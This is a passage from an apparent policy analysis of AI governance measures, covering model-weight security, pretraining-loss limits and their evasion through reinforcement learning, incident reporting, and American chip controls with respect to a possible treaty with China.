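**Security of model weights** has the broadest support. Delaney and colleagues found that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of their nine strategic visions. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could end an American lead or a defender's head start in a day, and could keep improving the model in secret during a halt. Security also makes slowing down less risky. But supporters of different routes disagree about protecting algorithms, because Plan A would have companies publish them while keeping the weights secret.

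Verification research costs little compared with the harm a wrong decision could do, and most of the equipment would take years to develop. Researchers also have to work out what to measure. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Pretraining loss is a precise number and has tracked progress well.

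A limit on pretraining loss would be easy to evade if it were the only limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A company held to a loss limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or use the time to develop better pretraining methods. Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing but thinks a complete system would have to make up for such weaknesses. Inspectors under the MIRI draft or Plan A would face the same problem, since they too would need to know how much capability a model had gained after pretraining.

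Incident reports are the best available evidence about how AI systems behave outside planned tests, and therefore about which row of the grid describes the world. They could also reveal a danger early enough for a government to change strategy. A company that reports honestly may look worse than a rival that hides its failures, which is a reason to require every company to report. Reports also need enough detail for outsiders to check them, and METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic lacked it.

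A wider American lead would help some approaches and hurt others. It is the whole aim of a first-mover strategy, and it would let American companies slow down for longer without falling behind China. But Plan A depends on China catching up enough that neither country fears conquest.

Chip controls, the main tool for widening the lead, both help and hinder a later treaty. They give American officials practice in tracking chips, a skill treaty inspectors would need. They also push China to build its own chip industry, which would be harder to inspect. A government that wants to keep a treaty possible could prioritize tracking and security, and could tell China in advance what verified limits it would accept in exchange for easing the controls.
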